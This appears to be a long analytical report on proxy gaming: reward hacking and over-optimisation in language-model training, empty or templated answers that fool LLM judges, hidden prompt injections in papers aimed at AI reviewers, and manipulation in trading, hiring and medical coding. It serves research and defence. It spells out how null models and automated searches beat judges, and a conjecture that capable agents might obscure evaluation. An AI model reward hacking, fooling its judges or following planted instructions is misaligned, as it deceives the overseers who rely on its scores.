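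In lecture slides on training with human feedback, Lambert describes the rise and fall as the recurring pattern in such runs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and co-workers in which steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement are also possible. For example, a proxy that overrates every answer equally does no harm, because the ranking of the answers stays the same.

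Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the writer directly on the human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* examines over-optimisation in methods of this kind. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that as the KL divergence grows, these methods degrade in much the same way as those that use a separate reward model.

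### Empty answers that model judges accept

Several public benchmarks use a language model to grade chat models because human votes take weeks to collect. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered "null models" in three such benchmarks, where the judge was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. A null model gives the same irrelevant answer to every question, so a human grader would give it no credit.

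| Benchmark | Best null model | Best verified real model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Text that only praised itself had win rates below 1%. The successful text imitated the layout of the judge's own grading form, so the judge failed to identify which answers it was comparing. A hand-written version won 76.8% on AlpacaEval. Zheng and colleagues then ran a program that made random changes to the opening of the text and kept those the judge favoured. The program used only questions from another public collection, but the resulting text still worked on the benchmark's 805 questions. Hidden instructions to automated reviewers are a similar trick.

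Two judges from Meta's Llama 3 family at first looked much more robust. The hand-written text won 2.9% of the time against the smaller one and 0.4% against the larger one. After the automated search, both figures rose to about 95%. A judge that resists hand-written text can therefore still fail against an automated search.

Ordinary validation would not have revealed this. A GPT-4 judge ranked models almost exactly as human annotators did (rank correlation 0.97). But the answers it judged were real attempts at the question, so the comparison gives little evidence about text that someone has optimised for the judge. Validating a poverty scorer on households that have not yet had a programme has the same limitation.

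Null models are deliberate cheating, but *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure that arose by itself during training. The researchers were using reinforcement learning to improve a writer, with a judge that saw each question, the writer's answer and a correct reference answer. The writer's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or word fragments). Most were stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one, and the judge kept marking them correct.

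Zhao and colleagues then tested ten answers with no content, some of them only punctuation, on five sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions. The table shows how often each judge wrongly accepted them.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
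| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may accept empty answers at different rates. Larger judges were not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model accepted the fewest empty answers but agreed with human graders barely more than chance would predict. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low rates and agreed well with human graders, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The 72-billion model accepted two thirds of the empty answers, even though it agreed closely with human graders on ordinary ones (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

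### Revision without training

The score can also drift without any training. In iterative self-refinement, a model writes a draft, a judge scores and criticises it, and the model revises it. The judge is often the same model with different instructions. The loop keeps revisions that raise the score, so it still selects for whatever the judge rewards.

Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of a report plus half a point for every confident phrase. The first draft has a quality of 4 and no confident phrases. Two rounds of revision correct mistakes, and both the score and a human reader's rating rise to 6. After that the judge detects no more mistakes, and each of the next eight rounds adds one confident phrase. The score reaches 10 while the human rating stays at 6.

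Using one model as both writer and judge probably widens the gap, because it will tend to miss its own mistakes. Zheng and colleagues also cite earlier findings that model judges favour longer answers and their own writing.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a case of this kind from work by Wahi (2026), in which changing only a prompt raised a model's score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score measured how well the model's stated reasons matched the expected ones. The model had copied the expected vocabulary and was no more precise at identifying defects. In a separate incident, corrupted labels led the same kind of process to delete correct compliance rules. These are individual cases, and the first compares the score with precision, not with human ratings, but it shows that a large gap between score and precision can arise without any training.

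### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that engineers can never eliminate these failures by patching each one, as they often try to do. They adapt an economic model of employees who neglect the parts of their work that nobody measures.

In their model, the quality of an agent's work has N dimensions, such as accuracy and brevity, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent has a fixed budget of effort, and more effort on a dimension improves it at a diminishing rate. The designer gives dimension i a weight of wᵢ. The agent behaves as if its weight were

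- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers the dimension
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

Here rᵢ is the weight in the evaluation, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour.

The main result is that the agent puts too little effort into every dimension that the evaluation leaves out. The agent's weights, relative to the designer's, are lowest on those dimensions, so effort moves away from them. In one example, three dimensions matter equally, the agent has 100 hours to spend, quality in each dimension is the square root of the hours spent on it, and λ is one half. The evaluation gives the first dimension a weight of 1.1, gives the second a weight of 3, and ignores the third.

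| Dimension | Designer's weight | Agent's weight | Ideal hours | Agent's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (evaluated) | 1 | 1.05 | 33.3 | 20.6 |
| Second (evaluated) | 1 | 2 | 33.3 | 74.7 |
| Third (not evaluated) | 1 | 0.5 | 33.3 | 4.7 |

The third dimension suffers most, as the theorem predicts, and the designer loses 11% of the achievable value. But the example contradicts one of Wang and Huang's corollaries, which states that an agent over-invests in any evaluated dimension whose evaluation weight exceeds its true weight. The first dimension meets that condition but gets 12.7 hours too few, because so much effort goes to the second. A developer who used their proposed index to find over-served dimensions before launch would wrongly flag the first.

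The claim that some value is always lost also needs an extra condition. If one dimension matters so much that both the designer and the agent would put all the effort there, the agent does exactly what the designer wants. Wang and Huang rule this out in part of their analysis by assuming that the first bit of effort on any dimension is enormously productive, but they state the result without that assumption.

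A more basic objection is that the proof assumes that some dimensions have no effect on the score, and "finite evaluation" does not guarantee this if it only means that the score is a small signal. A single number that summed all the dimensions using the designer's own weights would be as small a signal as possible, and an agent that maximised it would make no mistakes. Wang and Huang reply to a similar objection that one number loses information about the separate dimensions, which is true, but the agent only needs the total to be right. Their assumption is still realistic, because in practice nobody knows how to build such a score.

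They also argue that giving an agent more tools makes matters worse. Each tool adds a dimension to check (whether the agent used it correctly), and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, ten tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. A team that can check five dimensions per tool covers 91% of them with ten tools but only 10% with 100. The proof that coverage shrinks towards zero as tools are added is sound as long as spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs.

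Wang and Huang's conclusion that the distortion grows without limit does not follow from this. Suppose the dimensions matter equally, λ is one half, the evaluation uses the correct weights for what it covers, and quality is again the square root of effort. The designer loses 1.1% of the achievable value with ten tools and 3.5% with 100, but only 0.5% with 1,000. When the evaluation covers very little, it draws little effort away, and the agent divides the rest as the designer would. The loss could keep growing if the evaluation weights rose as coverage fell, but Wang and Huang do not assume this.

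The proved part also doesn't explain why true quality falls during training. In the three-dimension example, an agent with a bigger budget produces more true value, though always 11% less than the ideal. True value could fall if training raised λ, because at the same budget the shortfall grows from 11% to about 26% when λ is close to 1.

Wang and Huang also conjecture that an agent above some level of capability would spend part of its effort making its work harder to evaluate. Beyond that level, a more capable agent could leave the designer worse off. They acknowledge that a full proof would need to show how the net benefit of manipulation changes with capability, which they have shown only in part.

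Another gap is that their formula gives the agent no reason to damage the evaluation if the damage only removes dimensions from its coverage. The agent gives a dimension more weight when the evaluation covers it, so it would lose by its own measure. The conjecture therefore needs a confused evaluator to award points for quality that is not there.

Model judges sometimes do that, as the empty answers show. But those answers took no special capability, and the writer did nothing to weaken the judge, so they do not show a threshold. In the 2022 experiment, the larger writer exploited its proxy no more than the smaller one did. This is weak evidence against the conjecture, because Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes and considered neither capable of deliberate manipulation.

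### Ensembles, retraining and checkable rewards

An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. A developer can average their scores or, more cautiously, use the lowest one, so that an answer scores well only if every model rates it highly. The noise formula from the 2022 experiment gives an idea of the benefit. If a proxy's errors vary as much as true quality does, half of any gain in its score is real. Averaging four such models with unrelated errors raises the real share to 80%. If the four models share half of their error variance, the real share is only 62%, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67%.

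Reward models are likely to share errors because developers tend to build them from similar language models and train them on the same comparisons. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. One of them, by Eisenstein and co-workers, found that "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Asking one judge several times is a much weaker protection. Zhao and colleagues had each judge reason step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts. Qwen2.5-72B then accepted 50.9% of empty answers, down from 66.8%, but Qwen2.5-7B accepted 40.4%, up from 12.6%. The test changed the reasoning and the voting together, so it can't separate their effects.

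Retraining the judge worked far better on the same test. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model answers, cut each to its first sentence, and labelled the fragments as wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and used the combined set to train a 7-billion-parameter judge. It accepted 0.1% of the empty answers, compared with 1.1% for a similar judge trained without the fragments. Its worst case fell from 11.5% to 2.9%, and its agreement with human graders barely changed (0.90 versus 0.91). The general-purpose 7-billion model accepted 12.6%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training in grading, and the fragments removed most of the remaining false acceptances.

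The researchers kept the ten test answers out of the training data, so the repair carries over to some unseen text. They also found that other phrases with meanings similar to the known ones could fool unrepaired judges. An automated search is a more demanding test, and it took the Llama judges from almost complete resistance to almost complete failure. A low error rate on ten fixed answers is encouraging, but we can't use it to predict how a judge will perform against a writer that trains against it for weeks.

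One easy change is to show the judge only the answer and the reference, without the question. For Qwen2.5-72B, this cut wrong acceptances from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic. On general reasoning, they fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one set of questions, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on another. Without the question, a judge also often can't tell whether an answer to a general reasoning problem is right.

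Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh human comparisons as the writer changes. If k rounds of retraining divide the distance d equally, the formula of Gao and colleagues predicts a gain in the gold score of

βd log k.

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The formula assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds, and it must fail for very large k. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation and that the benefit shrinks with each round.

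*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result of training depends on how accurate the scorer is among the best answers, since optimisation ends up there. This suggests that new comparisons would be most useful among those answers. A scorer's average accuracy can look excellent even if it only separates bad answers from acceptable ones. The study uses rubrics, explicit lists of what a good answer should contain, as rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing one known fault may shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if a developer removes a reward model's preference for long answers, optimisation may start to exploit its preference for confident ones.

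A checkable reward replaces the learned scorer with a program that compares the final answer with the correct one by fixed rules, so impressive wording should make no difference. But the rules are rigid and probably reject many correct answers because of how the writer expressed them. On a benchmark of human-graded answers, Zhao and colleagues found that a rule-based checker for mathematics was right 67% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-4o and for their repaired 7-billion-parameter judge. On a harder set, the checker reached 76% and the other two about 84%. Training a writer on such a reward may waste effort on formatting, but that is usually a smaller problem than rewarding empty answers.

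The researchers did not test the checker on empty answers, so its advantage there is plausible but unmeasured. Checkable rewards also need a known correct answer. Mathematics problems come with one, but a poverty agency would have to send somebody to measure what a household consumes.

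## Automated systems on opposite sides of a transaction

In the language-model experiments, one developer usually owned both the writer and the scorer and wanted the scores to be accurate. When separate organisations own the two systems, one may profit from errors in the other's system, and neither can retrain the other's. Traders, power companies, authors, job applicants and hospitals can be in this position, and the evidence ranges from a criminal conviction to untested allegations.

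### Spoofing in financial markets

A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price. An exchange lists unfilled offers in an order book, and trading programs use it to predict where the price will go. Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone accepts them.

In an invented example, the best offer to buy a share is $10.00 and the best offer to sell is $10.04, with 500 shares waiting on each side. A spoofing program takes four steps:

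1. It makes a genuine offer to buy 100 shares at $10.01.
2. It offers to sell 4,400 shares at prices slightly above $10.04. Offers to buy now make up 11% of the book, compared with 50% at the start.
3. Another firm's program infers that the price is about to fall and sells 100 shares at once. The best price available is $10.01, so the spoofer buys them.
4. The spoofing program cancels its 4,400 offers to sell.

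The program can then reverse the process by placing large buy orders, and sell its 100 shares at $10.03. It gains only $2 per cycle but can repeat the cycle thousands of times. The firms whose programs relied on the order book lose money.

The large orders are binding until the spoofer cancels them, so the spoofer's main risk is that somebody accepts one first. Orders further from the current price carry less of that risk. This fits earlier research, cited in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025), which found that spoofers place their orders deep in the order book. The paper also cites Wang (2015), which found that spoofing is profitable, destabilises the market and is more likely when trading is busy.

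In 2015 a federal jury in Chicago convicted Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, of spoofing and fraud, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017. His programs placed small orders on one side of a futures market and large orders on the other, then cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. Traders often cancel orders for honest reasons, so prosecutors had to prove that Coscia already intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. The programmer who built the software testified about what Coscia had asked for.

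*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) reproduces spoofing in a simulated market, as a first step towards trading programs that learn to avoid it. The market had 500 traders who made random offers around a private valuation, 500 who traded whenever the price differed from their own valuation, and 10 fast programs that predicted short-term price moves from the order book. Over 1,160 simulated days, 200 of them without spoofing, the programs that read the order book did worse when a spoofer was active. Larger spoof orders harmed them more, up to a limit. The simulation shows which traders are exposed, but not how much spoofing costs in a real market, where firms may already discount suspicious orders.

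### Electricity prices and a runaway book price

Some electricity markets use a program to decide which plants run and what they are paid. Manheim points out that the program's criteria are known in advance, so a company that owns plants or power lines can plan its maintenance around them.

Suppose a city needs 100 megawatts, and every plant offers power at its running cost. One company owns a 60-megawatt plant that runs at $20 per megawatt-hour and a 40-megawatt plant that runs at $30. A rival owns a 50-megawatt plant that runs at $90. The program picks the cheapest plants that meet demand and pays them all the price offered by the most expensive plant it picked. Normally that price is $30, and the company earns $600 an hour above its running costs.

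The company then schedules maintenance that takes 10 megawatts of its second plant offline on a busy day. The program has to buy 10 megawatts from the rival, so the price for everyone rises to $90. The company sells less power but now earns $6,000 an hour, while the city's bill rises from $3,000 to $9,000. The program correctly prices the capacity it was offered and infers a shortage, but the company created that shortage by choosing when to do the repairs.

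Manheim gives Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a real case and describes its conduct as legal. But some of what Enron did in electricity markets was illegal. Timothy Belden, who ran its West Coast trading, pleaded guilty in 2002 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud over schemes in California's market. The evidence for the maintenance case is a brief account in Manheim's paper, which is weaker than a court's finding about a particular plant would be.

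The Amazon book prices mentioned earlier look similar but have a different cause. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for the textbook *The Making of a Fly*. He worked out that the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, while the second seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of updates multiplied both prices by about 1.268. At that rate, a $100 book reaches $23.7 million, roughly the peak price, in 52 rounds.

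Each program used the other's price as a measure of the book's value. Eisen guessed that the more expensive seller did not have a copy and planned to buy one from the cheaper seller if an order came in. The result was a runaway feedback loop in which neither program exploited a weakness in the other and neither seller gained, since no customer would pay the price. Either seller could have stopped the loop with a price ceiling, whereas a ceiling on electricity prices would limit what Enron could gain from a well-timed repair but not remove the incentive to time repairs that way.

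### Hidden instructions in research papers

Researchers who review papers for journals and conferences sometimes ask a language model to write the review, often against the rules. An author can exploit this by hiding instructions to the model in the paper, a form of prompt injection. Techdirt's *Is Including Hidden AI Prompts In Academic Papers Gaming The Peer Review* (2025) reports that the newspaper Nikkei Asia found such instructions in 17 preprints in 2025. They were written in white text or tiny fonts so that people would not see them. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) says that many of the prompts had identical wording and that one author got the idea from a post on X. That author later had a paper rejected because of the hidden prompt.

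These prompts may not have worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test of one that asked for a positive review with no negatives. The researchers added it to two papers that a conference had rejected and asked GPT-4o for a review five times. The model still mentioned weaknesses, and its reviews were very positive even without the prompt. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports tests in which hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism. A hidden prompt can therefore help an author only if the reviewer's own instructions allow a more favorable review and the model would not have written one anyway.

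In 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) treated attempted prompt injection by authors as misconduct, even though it had banned reviewers from using language models. Its statement (quoted in Willison, 2025) compares the author to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who is not allowed to accept it. Under the 2026 rules in ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the organisers can reject all of an author's submissions if one contains a prompt injection, whether or not all the co-authors knew. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, requires authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models, and rejects papers if their authors relied heavily on the models without disclosing it.

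Conference organisers also use hidden instructions to catch reviewers who break rules against using language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML did this. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling a language model to include both in its review. The chance of picking any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a review containing both was strong evidence that a model had read the file. Among reviewers who had agreed not to use language models, the organisers found 795 such reviews by 506 people. They rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule.

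These 795 reviews made up about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but the true number of violations was probably higher, because the method mostly catches people who upload the PDF and paste the result unedited, and it was publicly known for almost the whole review period. A person checked every flagged review, and the organisers estimated a 0.01% chance of even one false accusation. They also avoided ordinary AI-text detectors. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) notes that such detectors wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often.

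Before the deadline, the organisers tested leading models and found that most followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time. Hidden requests for praise may succeed less often, because hiding a paper's faults conflicts with what the reviewer asked for, while adding two harmless phrases does not.

The NeurIPS conference used a similar trap in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing eight papers, converted one to a Word document, saw the hidden text and assumed that the authors had put it there. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that he rejected the paper and withdrew the rejection only after he found hidden text in a second one. The organisers have told reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the papers. Reviewers cannot easily tell an author's prompt from an organiser's, but the organisers can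 check the file that the author submitted.

### When imperfect detection helps

*Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* (Gans, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, argues that catching every hidden prompt is not always best for peer review. In its model, authors submit good or bad papers and can hide instructions in them, referees can review by hand or use a low-effort AI review, and the organisers catch manipulation with some probability. Referees would rather delegate everything, and if they do so when the AI reviews are poor, the system collapses because acceptance is no longer a good sign of quality.

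A simplified example with invented numbers shows how partial detection could help. Suppose an AI reviewer accepts 80% of good papers and 30% of bad ones. A hidden prompt guarantees acceptance unless the organisers catch it, in which case they reject the paper. An author gains from a hidden prompt if the chance of escaping detection is higher than the paper's chance of being accepted without one.

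| Chance of detection | Who hides a prompt | What a detected prompt reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Everyone | Nothing about quality |
| 20% to 70% | Authors of bad papers | The paper is bad |
| Above 70% | Nobody | There are no prompts to detect |

If 50 of 100 papers are good and the organisers have a 40% chance of detecting manipulation, they catch 20 papers, all of them bad. Good papers then make up 62.5% of the remaining 80, up from half. In Gans's model, this kind of information leads referees to review some papers themselves instead of delegating all of them to AI. If detection is so strong that nobody manipulates, referees can delegate everything without worrying about manipulation. This is efficient if the AI reviews are accurate but disastrous otherwise.

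Gans has changed his view of when tolerating some manipulation is beneficial. In the abstract in RePEc's *nep-sog New Economics Papers* (2025), he claimed the benefit for AI reviews of intermediate quality and warned against zero tolerance. In the current abstract, he says the benefit exists only when AI reviews are of low quality and that strong detection is best at intermediate or high quality, so the argument for tolerance disappears as AI reviewers improve.

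The model also assumes that authors know how good their papers are and decide accordingly whether to hide a prompt. The identical prompts suggest that some authors copied one they had seen online. If authors with good papers also hide prompts, perhaps to protest careless reviewing, detecting a prompt reveals less about a paper's quality. A conference can deter manipulation with much weaker detection if it rejects every paper by an author who is caught. In the simplified example, suppose that an author who is caught also loses a second paper that was certain to be accepted. Authors with good papers then stop hiding prompts at a detection rate of 10% instead of 20%, and authors with bad papers stop at 35% instead of 70%.

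A journal can catch manipulation and still not know whether its reviews are good. In *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, Gans suggests that journals could give AI assessments to randomly chosen reviewers and compare how much the reviewers disagree under different policies. Journals could do this without knowing a paper's true quality. But if a hidden prompt has influenced the assessment, reviewers who all read it may agree because they share the same error.

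### Language models that screen job applications

Job applicants use language models to write their applications, and employers use language models to assess from those applications how suitable each applicant is. If the screening model gives higher scores to a particular style, applicants whose applications are written in that style gain an advantage without being better qualified. This counts as gaming even if the applicants never thought about the screening model.

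Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models prefer their own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widespread and had models rewrite the short summary in each from the rest of the résumé. They then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the original. They measured bias as the chance that a model picks its own version minus the chance that it picks the other. For the major models, this difference was 67 to 82 percentage points after adjusting for writing quality. By their regression formula, a difference of 82 points means that the model chose its own version 91% of the time.

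Adjusting correctly for quality is hard. Xu and colleagues controlled for features such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé, and also asked people which version was better. Only three people judged each pairing of writers, with 30 pairs of summaries each. Some of the apparent bias may therefore reflect better writing that the controls missed.

In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. The results were less consistent when language models wrote both of the résumés being compared. DeepSeek-V3 showed a clear bias toward its own writing over that of two other models, while GPT-4o showed no consistent bias.

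*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and newer experiment that compares the writing models with one another. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of 10 jobs, and nine of those models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the scoring models saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and those by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below it. When the scoring models also saw the candidate's CV, the largest average advantage for any writing model fell to 0.12 points.

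The screening models mostly rewarded letters that closely resembled the job advertisement. This similarity had nearly three times the weight of the next most important feature, readability. GPT-4o-mini imitated the advertisements more closely than any other writer, and its letters scored 0.44 points above average when the screeners received only the letter, but 0.05 points below average when they also received the CV. Echoing the advertisement helped less in the second case because the screeners could compare the letter with the CV.

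Small differences in scores can still change who gets an interview. Pagan and colleagues ranked the candidates by CV alone, then gave one model's letters to the top 25 and another model's letters to the bottom 25. When everyone's letters came from the same model, about two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places to weaker ones. In the worst pairing of different models, another 1.8 did (7.3% of the 25), roughly doubling the number displaced.

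This estimate is for the worst pairing, and most applicants would face a smaller disadvantage. The candidates had not applied for the jobs, and no human recruiter confirmed which were strong. The difference from the 23% to 60% in the earlier study doesn't necessarily mean that screeners have become fairer, because the two studies tested different things. Xu and colleagues compared model-written summaries with human-written ones and showed the screener only the summaries, while Pagan and colleagues compared models with one another and included the CV.

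### Medical coding

A hospital turns each patient's record into standard codes for diagnoses and treatments, and an insurer uses the codes to decide what to pay. If a program at the hospital finds more conditions in the records, the hospital earns more. The insurer's program then has to infer whether patients have become sicker, the old codes missed conditions, or the new codes exaggerate how sick they are.

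Suppose 300 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a serious complication, which adds $1,000 to the insurer's payment for each patient, but the hospital's human coders record it for only 200 of them. A coding program that finds the missing 100 raises the hospital's income by $100,000, which the insurer owes. If the program instead assigns the code to 400 patients, including all 300 who have the complication, the hospital receives another $100,000 that it is not owed. The insurer sees the number of codes double and can't tell from the total that half of the increase is legitimate.

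| | Human coders | Complete coding | Inflated coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the code | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| Share of sick patients who have the code | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of codes that are correct | 100% | 100% | 75% |

An insurer that checks only the patients with the code will find the 100 false codes but will not learn that the human coders missed 100 real cases. It may then wrongly treat the whole increase as inflation. A random sample of all patients would show both kinds of error. Refusing every additional code would save the insurer $200,000 but withhold $100,000 that it owes.

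Automated review by insurers can also cause harm. A lawsuit filed in 2023 accuses UnitedHealth, a large American insurer, of using a program to cut off elderly patients' nursing care too early. The lawsuit is not evidence that a hospital's program and an insurer's program were gaming each other. In a contest between them, the risk is that each side's response gives the other a reason to go further. If the insurer automatically rejects a tenth of all codes, a hospital that inflates its codes by a ninth recovers the loss, while an honest hospital loses a tenth of its income from those codes.

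### What the second system can check

The second system usually has some way to check what it receives, but rarely a way to check the fact that matters most.

| Case | What the second system or its owner can check | What the inputs alone cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | How often a trader cancels large orders | Whether the trader intends to cancel this one |
| Electricity | Whether the plant is offline | Whether the repair had to happen that day |
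| Peer review | Whether the file contains hidden instructions | Whether the research is sound |
| Hiring | Whether the letter agrees with the CV | Whether the CV is true and the person would do the job well |
| Medical coding | Whether the codes agree with the medical record | Whether the record describes the patient correctly |

Hidden instructions are the easiest of these to act on because an honest author has no reason to tell a reviewer's language model what to write. But honest traders cancel orders, power companies repair plants, and hospitals find diagnoses they had missed, so a rule that punished any of these actions would also punish people who had done nothing wrong.

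Trading programs also have less time to check for deception than employers or insurers, who have days to compare documents before they decide. A trading program has to act before it can know whether an order was genuine. An exchange can punish the spoofer later, but by then the rival firm has already sold its shares and taken the loss.

Comparing documents works only if the first party does not control both of them. An employer can check a cover letter against a CV, but the same applicant supplies both, possibly with help from the same language model. Likewise, if a hospital uses one program to draft its medical notes and another to code them, the codes may match notes that are wrong. The insurer would then need a blood test or a second examination to detect the error.

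## Scoring rules that anticipate manipulation

A designer who cannot check every signal can still choose a scoring rule that accounts for manipulation. *Strategic Classification*, by Moritz Hardt and three co-authors, treats this as a game. The designer first publishes a rule and commits to it, and the people it scores then change their signals if a better result is worth the effort or expense. The best rule classifies people most accurately after they have responded, and it is usually not the rule that best fits the original data.

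### Committing to a rule

Suppose an agency wants to help households with natural scores of 40 or below. Lowering a score by one point costs any household $10, and the aid is worth $50. If the agency publishes a cut-off of 40, households between 40 and 45 will lower their scores to qualify. If it publishes a cut-off of 35 instead, households at 40 or below can reach it for $50 or less, while those above 40 would have to spend more than the aid is worth. The agency now classifies everyone correctly, but households between 35 and 40 must spend up to $50 to get aid that was meant for them.

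This is easy to solve because a single number describes how far each household can change its signals. Hardt and his co-authors prove a more general result for "separable" costs, where changing the signals from x to z costs c₂(z) − c₁(x), or zero if that is negative. Households with the same c₁ can reach the same signals, so the designer only has to find the right cut-off on c₁. They also give an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule from sample data.

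For general costs, even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard to find, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. The problem is difficult because accepting a pattern of signals admits everyone who can imitate it, and shopkeepers might find one pattern easy to fake and farmers another. The designer has to find a set of patterns that the poor can reach and others cannot, and with only 50 patterns there are about a million billion sets to choose from.

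Some designers also cannot commit to a rule. In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik contrast search engines and government aid programmes, which can commit, with competitive markets such as lending on credit scores. A market settles on whatever use of the scores looks best given the current data. A designer who has deliberately reduced the weight on manipulable data is similarly tempted to raise it, because the data will seem to justify a larger weight.

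### The strategy-robust estimator

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, build the response into the regression itself. They take the formula given earlier, in which a person with natural signals x and cost matrix C moves to x + C⁻¹b, and choose a and b to minimise

E[(y − a − b′(x + C⁻¹b))²].

Here y is the score the designer would like to give, such as true consumption, and E is the average over people, whose costs may differ.

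Ordinary regression instead minimises E[(y − a − b′x)²]. This formula does not include the cost of faking a signal, so a signal gets the same weight whether it is cheap or expensive to fake. LASSO, a variant, adds a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes weak ones to zero. If the signals are unrelated and on the same scale, LASSO reduces every weight by the same amount, so the weaker predictor's weight reaches zero first, even if that predictor is the one nobody can fake.

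If everyone has the same costs, changing the intercept a corrects the whole shift in the score, so the best b is the one from ordinary regression, even if some signals are much easier to move than others. When people's costs differ, the shift, b′C⁻¹b, varies from person to person and adds noise that no intercept can remove.

An example shows how the estimator handles that noise. Suppose that y is 1.4 times an easy signal plus 1 times a hard signal, plus some unavoidable error. The signals are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. They cost 1/g and 8/g to move, where g is a person's gaming ability, which also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to everything else. With the intercept corrected for the average shift, the squared error beyond the unavoidable part is

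(1.4 − b₁)² + (1 − b₂)² + (b₁² + b₂²/8)².

The first two terms are the loss of fit on natural behaviour, and the last is the noise from manipulation.

| Rule | Weight on easy signal | Weight on hard signal | Extra error before people respond | Extra error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0 | 4.35 |
| LASSO, when the hard signal drops out | 0.40 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
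| Easy signal removed by hand | 0 | 0.97 | 1.96 | 1.97 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The robust rule keeps the easy signal at about half its natural weight, which works much better than trusting it fully or discarding it.

The example also shows why commitment to the robust rule matters. If the agency followed standard practice and updated the rule by running an ordinary regression on the data it produces, both weights would come out at 0.92. People would respond more strongly to the larger weight on the easy signal, and the extra error would rise from 0.85 to 1.14.

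Björkegren and colleagues simulate a more severe case with 10,000 people and three signals. Ordinary regression has a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people respond to the rule. With repeated retraining, the error still swings between about 1,100 and 8,400 after a thousand rounds, even though each new rule looks accurate on the data used to train it. The robust rule has an error of about 7 both in training and in use.

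### The experiment in Nairobi

The estimator depends on a model of how people behave and could do more harm than good if that model is wrong. Björkegren and his co-authors tested it on the 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi whose manipulation costs were described earlier. Their app imitated digital lenders, which decide on loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. It recorded over 1,000 indicators, including calls, texts, battery level and location. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what the app inferred about them.

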